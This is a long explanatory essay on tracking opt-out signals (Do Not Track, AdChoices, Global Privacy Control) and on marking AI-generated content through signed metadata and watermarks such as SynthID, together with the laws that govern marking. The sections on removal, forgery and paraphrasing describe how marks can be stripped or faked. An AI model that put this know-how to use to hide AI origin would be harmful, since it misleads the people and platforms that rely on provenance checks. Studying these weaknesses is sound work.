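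In July 2010 the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, told a Senate committee that the agency was exploring a "do-not-track" list, and in December its staff endorsed the idea. *Some Technical Clarifications About Do Not Track*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, rated the odds of a bill in the new Congress "quite good".

Advertising trade associations had been drafting their own principles since 2008. In autumn 2010 they launched AdChoices, which put a small icon on or beside behavioural ads. The icon led to a website where people could refuse such ads from any or all of the participating companies, which eventually numbered 114. The associations ran the programme through a new body, the Digital Advertising Alliance. In *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*, its managing director, Mastria (2013), told senators that the icon appeared more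 than a trillion times a month. The committee's chairman had introduced a Do Not Track bill, and the alliance was openly trying to forestall legislation. Mastria argued that the programme's success "obviates the need for new legislation". Congress never passed the bill, but bills fail for many reasons, and AdChoices may have made little difference.

The industry policed its own rules. Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011), in *AdChoices?*, checked the top 100 websites a few months after the launch and found many breaches of the notice requirements. Mastria said that the Council of Better Business Bureaus had since brought 19 cases and that every company involved had followed its recommendations, but this is weak evidence about companies that nobody investigated.

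### What users understood

*Privacy Tool User Studies* (Cranor, 2012) summarises two tests by a group at Carnegie Mellon University. In August 2011 the group interviewed 48 non-technical residents of Pittsburgh and had each try one of nine tools for limiting behavioural advertising. Every tool had major problems, such as jargon or unsuitable default settings. Most participants did not recognise the AdChoices icon, and none realised that clicking it led to an opt-out page.

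That December the group tested icons and taglines on 1,505 people who were busy with another task online. According to *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?*, half of them remembered the ads, but only 12% correctly remembered the taglines attached to them. Of those who saw the tagline "AdChoices", 45% thought its purpose was to sell advertising space, and 27% thought it offered a way to stop tailored ads. "Why did I get this ad?" and "Configure ad preferences" worked better. Most participants also believed that opting out would end all tracking, but companies could still collect browsing data for purposes such as market research and product development.

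Few people opted out. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) studied sales on an ad exchange and found that people who had opted out saw only 0.23% of American ads. Those ads earned 52% less than comparable ads shown to other people. Multiplying the two figures gives a loss of about 0.12% of revenue, so AdChoices cost the industry very little.

Mastria's figures suggest that most people who would have opted out never found the opt-out site, although he thought many chose not to opt out because they preferred relevant ads. About 5.2 million people visited the site in 2012, and nearly a million, almost one in five, opted out. Visitors probably cared more about privacy than other people did, and some later lost their opt-outs by clearing their cookies, but these factors probably do not fully explain the gap between a fifth and 0.23%.

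### How Do Not Track worked

Do Not Track came from outside the advertising industry. In 2007 public interest groups asked the FTC for a list of the domains that advertisers used for tracking, so that browsers could block them. In 2010 a different idea prevailed, in which the browser sends a message asking sites not to track the user. Soghoian and a fellow researcher, Sid Stamm, had built a prototype for Firefox in 2009, but no advertising firm showed interest. Stamm later joined Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and he and two Stanford researchers submitted the proposal that became the basis for a standard.

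A browser loads a page by sending a separate request for each part of it, including the parts that come from ad networks. When Do Not Track is on, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to every request, which means the user prefers not to be tracked. "DNT: 0" means the user allows tracking, and no DNT line means the user has not chosen.

Sending the line does not block any cookies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published the final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019). The specification "does not define requirements on what a recipient needs to do" to comply. An ad network could ignore the line without breaking the standard, much as some social platforms drop the data that marks an image as AI-made.

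A browser can block cookies without advertisers' cooperation. In February 2013 Mozilla announced that Firefox would block third-party cookies, the kind that ad networks set. Mastria predicted that a few large companies would end up controlling online content, and more than 700 small publishers signed a letter asking Mozilla to reconsider. They had a point about competition, because a large site can still learn a lot from what people do on its own pages, while a small one depends on ad networks. Blocking cookies also does not stop other tracking techniques. A survey of web tracking, *SoK* (2025), notes that an opt-out signal covers every technique if the site honours it.

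### The White House pledge

On 23 February 2012 the Obama administration published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" and announced a pledge by the advertising industry. According to the White House's *We Can't Wait*, companies that delivered nearly 90% of behavioural ads, including Google and Microsoft, had agreed to honour consumers' choices about tracking, and the FTC would enforce the commitment. The administration also said it would work with Congress on legislation, so it did not present the pledge as a replacement for a law.

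The alliance's own text was narrower. The pledge applied only if the browser had told users that some data collection might continue and the user, rather than the browser's maker, had switched the signal on. The next day Zaneis (2012), the general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, told the W3C's working group that the advertisers had not agreed to change their existing principles, to cover the sites that people visit on purpose, or to adopt a W3C standard that differed from those principles. A White House fact sheet, however, had described the deal as a commitment to use the W3C's technology.

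### The quarrel over Internet Explorer

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the Do Not Track signal by default. eWeek's *Microsoft's Do Not Track Default in IE 10 May Break Rules* quotes Dean Hachamovitch, who ran the browser business, as predicting that consumers would prefer privacy-minded products to those "designed primarily to gather their data". That description fitted Google, a rival that depended far more on advertising than Microsoft did. Microsoft may have acted partly to raise Google's costs, though it sold ads too and belonged to the alliance.

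Roy Fielding, a co-author of the standard, objected that the signal's only purpose was "to express a non-default option". IAPP (2012), a privacy professionals' association, reported that he had written a patch to make Apache, the most widely used web server software, ignore the new browser's signal. He argued that recipients would respect the signal only if they believed a person had chosen it, and the final specification reflects the same view. But advertisers tracked people who had never opened their browser settings, even though those people had not chosen tracking either.

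In October the alliance announced that it would not require companies to honour a signal that a browser sent by default, according to Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*. If a browser with a quarter of the market sent the signal by default and every advertiser honoured it, the 52% discount that Johnson and colleagues measured would reduce ad revenue by 13%, about a hundred times the cost of AdChoices. The real loss would probably be smaller, because advertisers would bid more for untracked users if they had fewer tracked ones to choose from.

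Firefox users had to tick a box themselves to turn on the signal, so Fielding's objection did not apply there. The alliance rejected that signal too, because the box did not explain that some data collection might continue. Fourteen months after the pledge, the alliance had still not put it into effect.

### The end of the standards talks

The W3C's working group had been trying since September 2011 to settle what the signal should require. In July 2013 it rejected a proposal from the alliance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013). Under the proposal, companies would have kept less data on the exact pages a person visited, but could still have recorded general interests, such as "interested in travel". Someone who objects to being profiled at all would still consider that tracking.

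On 17 September Mastria (2013) wrote to the W3C that the alliance was leaving. He complained that after two years the group had not defined "tracking", the harm it wanted to prevent, or the effect of a user's choice. Privacy advocates were frustrated too. Jonathan Mayer, one of the Stanford researchers behind the original proposal, had already resigned and complained of "the absence of process". But the alliance had less to lose from failure, since AdChoices continued. Associations Now (2014) reported the following June that the alliance had asked the W3C to drop the effort.

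The final specification defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where it arose. But the alliance had left the group long before then. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard or planned to.

### Global Privacy Control

The researchers Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck proposed a successor to Do Not Track called Global Privacy Control. According to *Technical Report* (2025), they worked with browser makers, including Mozilla and Brave, and with publishers such as The New York Times and The Washington Post. Global Privacy Control is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, a one-bit signal that the browser sends to every site. But it is a narrower request that businesses not sell the user's personal information or share it for advertising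 on other sites.

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 already gave Californians the right to refuse this. As *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) explains, the law covers businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or get half their revenue from selling that data.

In 2022 California reached a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora over its failure to honour the signal. *SoK* treats the settlement as establishing that ignoring the signal breaks the law. A settlement sets no legal precedent, but this one showed other companies that the state would enforce the rule. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business that sells or shares data must treat the signal as a valid opt-out for that browser and any profile linked to it, even if the person's settings on that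 site allow the sale. The W3C's group never agreed on who had to act or what they had to do.

A 2025 law, AB 566, extends the duty to browser makers, who must include an opt-out signal from 2027. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicts that it will also help people in other states. Business groups opposed the bill. CalChamber's *CMC Economic and Fiscal Impacts of AB 566* (2025) forecast fewer ad-supported websites and less content if many people opted out without understanding the consequences. The 52% discount gives that warning some support.

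Compliance with GPC is still poor. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports a March 2026 audit of 7,634 websites, which found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) examined the websites of about 2,070 American banks and found 64 that respected it, though the law may not cover smaller banks. However, *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) cites a measurement in which turning on the signal reduced one class of hard-to-remove cookies by an average of 30%.

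Outside researchers cannot tell how many of these companies broke the law, because they can see data leave the browser but not the contracts that govern its use. After a user opts out, a site may still pass data to a "service provider" whose contract forbids the provider to use the data for its own business.

### How much the legal duty explains

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes the failure of Do Not Track to its reliance on self-regulation. It attributes the failure of P3P, an earlier system in which websites described their data practices in machine-readable form, to a lack of enforcement. It finds that compliance with Global Privacy Control is improving steadily but slowly. California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions. In these cases, companies that lost money by obeying a signal mostly ignored it until a law required them to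 act, and many still ignore it.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the legal duty, because other things changed too. California's law also defined what people were refusing, which removed the argument that had stalled the W3C's group. Global Privacy Control had large publishers behind it, and it appeared years later, when the public had heard far more about data collection. A better test would send the same signal to the same sites from a state with the duty and from one without it, then compare what the sites do. Both kinds of state still exist. *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control* (Gilbert, 2026) counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, more than half of which require or recommend that companies respect such signals.

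Regulators are now trying to make compliance easier to see. On 4 December 2026 the California agency, now called CalPrivacy, opened formal public comment on its new rules for opt-out signals (CalPrivacy 2026). Gilbert describes a related recommendation that sites tell visitors whether they have received and honoured the signal. Regulators could then check the notice against the site's contracts to see whether it was false.

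## How AI content marking works and what it catches

Do Not Track did nothing unless the companies that received the signal acted on it. Provenance marking, which attaches information to content to show where it came from or that AI made it, needs even more cooperation. The company running the AI system has to add the mark, and the mark has to survive cropping, conversion, copying and reposting. Then somebody with the right detector has to look for it and tell viewers the result.

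AI companies put marks either in a file's metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture or sound, or in the content itself as a watermark.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Sony, the Associated Press, Google and OpenAI. The standard's signed record, called a Content Credential, can show which camera took a picture, which software edited it or which AI system generated it, according to a Washington Post investigation in the AI Incident Database.

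The software that makes the file computes a short fingerprint of the content, then signs the fingerprint and the record with a private key. To check the file, another program recomputes the fingerprint and verifies the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the content or the record, the check fails. The signer can safely publish the public key because it cannot create signatures. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), any C2PA-aware tool can read the credentials that Claude models attach to image files.

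Deleting a credential is much easier than faking one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting, re-saving or screenshotting a file can remove the metadata. A valid credential shows only who signed the record. If someone photographs a fake picture on a screen, a camera that adds credentials will sign the photograph like any other.

### Watermarks in images, sound and video

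A watermark stays with the content even when the metadata is lost. The most widely used system is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it marks pictures. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image. A second network, the decoder, scores an image for whether the mark is present.

The developers train the two networks together. They show the decoder marked and unmarked images after random edits such as cropping and compression, and adjust both networks to reduce its mistakes. They also limit how far a marked image may differ from the original, because a more visible mark is easier to detect after edits but lowers picture quality. After training, they choose the score that counts as a detection, which sets the rate of false alarms.

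The encoder works on finished images, so Google can use one watermark for all its image models. It can also hide a payload, a short coded message that tells the decoder, for example, which customer's system made the image. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, the payload can also help restore lost metadata, because the detector can use the identifier in it to look up the original record.

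Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits, including rotation, filters, compression and added text. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. It found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best competing system found 90.62% and 83.37% under the same conditions. Google's researchers ran this test, and it covered edits that ordinary users make, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

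SynthID marks audio by changing the waveform. In video, it marks each frame and treats the soundtrack separately. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google's checking tool can therefore find a mark in ten seconds of a clip's audio but none in its frames.

### The green list

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to work through the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes one method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates it has scored. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous token to set a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens. The model will tend to pick a green word when several would do equally well,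 but the bonus makes almost no difference when only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

A detector that can reproduce the green lists doesn't need the language model. It works out the list for each position in the text and counts the green words. People who know nothing about the lists use green words about half the time.

Take a text of 200 words, counting each word as one token. By chance, about 100 would be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. Suppose the detector counts 130. The score, *z*, is the excess divided by the standard deviation:

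*z* = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. The signal also grows with length. If 65% of the words in an 800-word text are green, *z* doubles to 8.5, because the excess of green words quadruples while the standard deviation only doubles.

Suppose someone replaces half of the 200 words without knowing the lists. If the new words form one block, the 100 original words still contain about 65 green ones and the new words about 50, for a total of 115, and *z* falls to 2.1. Scattered replacements lower *z* further, because each word sets the list for the next one. A word keeps its colour only if neither it nor the word before it has changed, as is the case for about a quarter of the words. The expected count is then 107.5 and *z* is 1.1, a score that about one unmarked text in seven would reach.

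In their own test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens and detected 98.4% of them with a threshold of *z* = 4. In most of the passages they missed, the model had little choice of words, for example because it was nearly copying text it had memorised.

### False alarms over a billion documents

The threshold matters much more when a platform scans everything than when a teacher checks one essay. The table shows how many false alarms each threshold would cause among a billion unmarked documents.

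| Threshold (*z*) | Green words needed out of 200 | False-alarm rate | False alarms per billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 117 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3.09 | 122 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4.00 | 129 | 1 in 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 4.24 | 130 | 1 in 90,000 | 11,000 |

Researchers often report detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, which would be far too high for scanning the web. A university that checked 50,000 human-written essays a year would wrongly flag about 500 at that rate, and about one every two years at a rate of 0.001%. A stricter threshold would also catch fewer marked texts than those studies report.

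Real false-alarm rates can also be higher than the formula predicts. The formula uses a smooth curve to approximate a count of whole words, and an exact calculation for 130 green words gives a rate of one in 75,000. Repetition is a larger problem because the detector counts a phrase that happens to be green each time a person uses it, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of words once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise reports more false alarms from this kind of score than the formula predicts.

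### SynthID for text

Google's text watermark chooses each token through a knockout tournament scored with a secret key. In the three-round example in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the system draws eight candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. Candidates compete in pairs until one is left, with the higher score winning and ties settled at random. Most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds, which software can compute without drawing every candidate.

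The detector uses the same key to recompute each word's scores, then averages them across the text. Unmarked text should average about one half, and marked text should average more because the winning words tended to have high scores.

The method depends on the model having a choice of words, as a single round shows. Suppose two words are equally likely. Half the time, the two candidates are the same word, and the winner scores 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the candidates differ, and the winner scores 1 with probability 0.75, the chance that at least one of them does. Averaging the two cases gives 0.625. But if one word is 99% likely, the winner scores 1 with probability only 0.505, which is almost no signal. Code and short factual answers leave the model few choices, so they carry little of the watermark.

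Unlike the green list, this version of the tournament doesn't change how likely the model is to choose each word when averaged over all possible random scores. Google tested the effect on quality by giving watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot. Across about 20 million responses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates barely differed between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

Google says more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio have been marked with SynthID (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI also uses the system for images, and Rijo lists ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA among the other adopters. Anthropic, which has signed an EU code on marking, uses a version of SynthID's text watermark in Claude.

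### Does the text watermark survive?

Outside researchers cannot test the versions of the watermark that Google and Anthropic run, because the companies have not released the keys, settings or error rates. They can test Google's public code on models that anyone can download. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested it on two such models, using 500 questions and 364 programming problems. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did little better than chance on code. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. On code, it lowered one model's success rate by 3.1 percentage points and did not lower the other's.

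Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the scores, and Google also supplies a trained one that may do better. Other results vary widely. *AliMark* (2026) reports that SynthID detection ranged from 45% to 100% on unedited text at the same false-alarm rate, depending on the model and dataset. The detector in Tamim and Khan's *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) missed 24 of 30 unedited marked texts, but the sample was very small and the detector often returned "uncertain" instead of a verdict. Text length, how much choice the model had and the detector's strictness can all affect the result, so none of these figures is a detection rate for Gemini or Claude.

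The evidence on paraphrasing is more consistent. Light editing often leaves a text watermark in place, but rewriting usually destroys it. In *AliMark*, four paraphrasing programs reduced detection of the green-list watermark from at least 98% to 1% or less. Detection of SynthID was as high as 44% after the weakest program, but no more than 3.4% after a general-purpose chatbot paraphrased the text. Tamim and Khan found that the SynthID mark was lost in 58 of 59 paraphrases of texts where it had been detected, and that the detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts. *VOW* (2026) reports that several text watermarks mostly survived synonym replacement if the passage was long enough, but none remained reliably detectable after a paraphrase.

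### Removal and forgery

Surviving ordinary cropping is weak evidence that an image watermark can withstand deliberate removal. TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* reports that in 2023 Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland removed every image watermark it tested and also added watermarks to images made by people. The work predates the current version of SynthID, so it doesn't give a failure rate for today's system. But Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

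Forgery may do more harm than removal, because a forged mark can make a genuine photograph look like an AI fake or make a company seem responsible for something its system never produced. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that researchers at ETH Zürich forged text watermarks about 80% of the time in experiments and removed them about 85% of the time. A court or employer that treated a detected mark as proof would be assuming that nobody had a reason to forge it.

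### Who can run the detector

The risk of forgery is one reason to keep watermark keys secret. Hof (2026) explains in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* that anyone with the key can work out the smallest change that removes the mark, or write text that carries it. A provider can let people submit content for checking without showing them the key, but the provider then decides who may use the detector and how strict it is. Anyone who thinks the detector has wrongly flagged their writing has to rely on the same company to review the result. Nemecek and colleagues point to published schemes in which anyone can check a mark with a public key but cannot forge one, so secrecy is partly a design choice.

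Access to detection tools and the media they cover vary by company. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* tells users to upload an image to the chatbot and ask whether Google's AI made it. The EBU, an association of European broadcasters, notes that OpenAI's detector covers still images and audio but not video. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, independent researchers and schools, and to some business customers. Anyone can use its separate tool for reading credentials in files.

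In August 2026 the online publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies whose systems generate images, video or audio. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

### Whether platforms show the marks

Most people will never upload a picture to a detector, so they depend on the social media platform to read the mark and show a label. Platforms also let users declare AI content themselves, as CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains, but someone who wants to deceive has no reason to do so.

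In October 2025 Indicator published the results of a test of 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. Meta's generator did not appear to add any C2PA metadata.

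Better marking can produce better labelling, and every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits. But these were easy cases, because the auditor used well-known generators, tested platforms that had promised to label AI content, and did not try to hide that the content was AI-generated.

Viewers then have to notice and understand the label, which most people failed to do with AdChoices. Indicator reports that ordinary users struggle to interpret AI labels too. Neither finding shows whether a label changes what people believe about a picture. Unlabelled posts may affect those beliefs as much as labelled ones. Anyone who took a missing label on Instagram to mean that an image was real would have been wrong about 90 of the 105 test images.

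### What a missing mark proves

A mark can identify only content from a system that adds it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) examined seven leading AI companies in July 2025 and found that only Google was marking text in its products. It found no marks on text or images from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Coverage has since grown, and Anthropic now marks text from its current Claude models and many of its older ones. But it warns on its support page that some older models may not produce a reliable watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

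Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to watermark. As Hof explains, the software that runs a model, rather than the model itself, adds SynthID's text watermark. A person who runs an open model on their own computer can therefore leave it out. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that detecting other companies' unmarked text requires other methods.

Cooperation also makes detection less accurate as more companies take part. Hof imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each with its own key. Anyone checking a text would have to use 100 detectors. If each wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, about 63% of human-written texts would trigger at least one. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each detector would need a threshold strict enough to wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked text in 10,000,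 and would therefore miss more marked texts. A shared service could run all 100 detectors for users, but it would still need the stricter thresholds.

How much a missing mark lowers the chance that AI wrote a text depends on how much AI text is marked and how often detectors find the marks. Suppose AI wrote half of a set of 400-token texts, 60% of the AI texts came from systems that add a mark, and a detector with the right keys catches 56% of marked texts. The detector would then flag about 34% of the AI texts. If it also flags 1% of human texts, a negative result lowers the chance that AI wrote a text only from 50% to 40%.

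A detected mark is strong evidence that AI was involved in producing a text, but it doesn't show that AI was the author. Anthropic notes that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a person writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the translation carries the mark because every English word comes from Claude. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. A rule that treats every mark as a sign of deception would therefore catch people who use AI for translation, including many who write in a second language.

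### Privacy

Provenance records can also expose people who never used AI. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a report by WITNESS, which supports rules on AI transparency but worries about how companies implement C2PA. In the report's fictional example, a documentary maker installs editing software that attaches her account details to every file by default. She films a confrontation between managers and workers, then tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation. She doesn't know about the setting, so the file she sends includes her name.

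Viewers face a risk too, because checking a file's credentials can leave a record of what they looked at. WITNESS also warns that a government could require creators to identify themselves in the credentials before publishing. The C2PA specification would not have to change for this, because it already allows identity fields.

Text watermarks, as published, pose a smaller risk of identifying users, since SynthID's text method stores no message in the words. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a separate key, then identify which customer generated a text by finding the key that matches it. The text would look the same, so only an audit of the company's keys could confirm that it isn't doing this. Image watermarks can carry a message, and 136 bits would be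 more than enough to give every user a unique number.

### Which harms marking could reduce

Gowal and colleagues write that SynthID alone will not solve misinformation or impersonation. How much it can help depends on who makes the content, who can check it, and whether knowing it is AI-generated would prevent the harm.

Marking probably does little against a prepared scammer, who can choose a voice or video generator that doesn't mark its output. A person who gets a call from someone impersonating a relative has to decide within minutes whether it is real, usually without a detector. A bank or phone company could check recordings for marks automatically, but only for the systems whose detectors it can use. Marks may be more useful afterwards, when investigators want to know which company's system produced a clip.

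**Sexual deepfakes.** A sexual image of a real person humiliates them even when every viewer knows it is fake, so labeling it as AI-generated does not prevent that harm. Marking could still help platforms find cropped or compressed copies, or help investigators trace the generator, but people who make such images with an open model can avoid the mark. Blocking the images at the generator and removing them from platforms would address the harm more directly.

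Marking has a better chance against election deception, because the harm comes from people believing something false, and much of the content passes through a few large platforms that could check it for marks. It would help most with images that people make in popular apps and share without trying to hide their origin. An organised campaign could use a system that doesn't mark its output, or forge a mark on a genuine video so that the public dismisses it. Signed metadata from cameras could help a news organisation show that footage is real, if the metadata survives publication and does not reveal a source who needs anonymity.

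A watermark can catch undisclosed AI text when people paste long passages from a participating chatbot without rewriting them. These people may include many careless students and writers of fake reviews. Paraphrasing defeats the watermark, so it will tend to catch those who made the least effort to hide. Accusing an individual requires a very low false-alarm rate and a way to tell whether the AI wrote the text or only translated or edited it. The watermark is better suited to uses where single errors matter less, such as estimating how much AI text a website carries or, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest, keeping AI text out of training data for new models.

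## Who shaped the rules on marking AI content

Since 2023, lawmakers in California and the European Union have been deciding who must mark AI content, who must detect the marks and who must tell viewers. For images, sound and video, they mostly gave AI companies duties the companies had already offered to take on. But the companies had not offered to mark text, and OpenAI chose not to release its working text watermark.

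### The 2023 offer

In the White House commitments of July 2023, seven companies agreed to develop a method, such as a watermark or provenance data, for marking AI-generated audio and visual content. They also agreed to build tools that could check whether their own systems had made a given file. The commitments did not cover text and included no deadline or penalty for failing to meet them.

Companies were slow to adopt watermarking. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote in *AI Watermarking* (2026) that, as of September 2025, they knew of only three companies that had used imperceptible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. All three had signed the 2023 commitment, but so had four other companies. One of the four,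 OpenAI, had been attaching signed metadata to its images since early 2024, which the commitment also allowed.

Fábrega and colleagues think companies have little commercial reason to mark content, because marking may put users off. They expect companies to put other priorities first unless there is outside pressure.

### California's three bills

In 2024 California's legislature considered AB 3211, which would have required AI companies to mark their systems' output and large online platforms to label it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*, the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, called the bill "unworkable". The group said it did not oppose watermarks themselves, but it objected in part to the short deadlines for reporting watermark failures. Legislators dropped the reporting duty. OpenAI then endorsed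 the bill, and Microsoft and Adobe reportedly did the same.

The deadlines may well have been too short, but removing the duty altogether meant companies would not have had to tell anyone when a watermark stopped working. The rest of the bill would have required little extra of OpenAI for images, which it was already marking. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that standards could help people recognise "photorealistic AI-generated content". AB 3211 did not become law before the session ended.

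SB 942 did become law that September. It covers companies whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and give the public a free detector. The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, and each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. The law turned the 2023 offer into an enforceable duty for the same kinds of content. It did not require anyone to mark text, and it put no duty on social media platforms.

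AB 853, passed in 2025, postponed SB 942 by seven months, to 2 August 2026. It also revived the idea of platform duties. From 2027, large platforms must check uploads for provenance data that follows a recognised standard and show users what they find. Websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer systems that do not add the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let buyers attach provenance data to what they capture.

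### Europe adds text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It requires providers of generative AI systems to make the systems' output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre. The requirement covers text as well as audio, images and video, and took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

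The Act gives the job of labelling to "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems professionally. They must tell the public when an image, sound recording or video is a deepfake. The duty for text is much narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most marked text will therefore never carry a visible label.

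The Act does not specify how to mark AI content. The European Commission left that to a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026 after two drafts and consultation with companies, academics and online platforms. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), providers that sign the code must generally combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. They must also supply detectors, usually free of charge. "Forensic" detection, which looks for AI content that has lost its marks, is optional under the code because the methods are not yet good enough.

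| Measure | Who marks | Who detects | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023, voluntary) | Seven companies, for audio and visual content | Each company, for its own content | Nobody |
| SB 942 (California) | Large AI providers, for images, video and audio | The same providers, through a free public tool | Users, if they choose a visible mark |
| AB 853 (California) | Camera and recorder makers, as an option for buyers, from 2028 | Large platforms, from 2027 | Large platforms, from 2027 |
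| Article 50 and the code (EU) | All providers of generative AI systems, including for text | The same providers | Organisations that publish deepfakes or certain unreviewed text |

The first draft of the code would also have bound signatories that make AI models but leave it to others to build products on them. The final version only encourages those companies to add marks. Slaughter and May point out that Article 50 itself applies only to finished systems, so the first draft had gone beyond the law. The change spared model makers a duty, but it may be less of a concession to industry than it looks.

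Companies do not have to sign the code, but if the European Commission judges it adequate, those that do can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Others have to prove compliance by some other means and may get more requests for information. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that have signed.

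### The text watermark that OpenAI held back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the company was divided because releasing the watermark seemed responsible but could hurt the business. Fábrega and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if OpenAI watermarked its text. The Verge describes the result more mildly, saying that some users would use ChatGPT less.

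OpenAI gave different reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the method highly accurate, but said people could easily defeat it by translating the text or having another AI model reword it. It also worried that the method could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, and that even a low rate of false alarms would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text.

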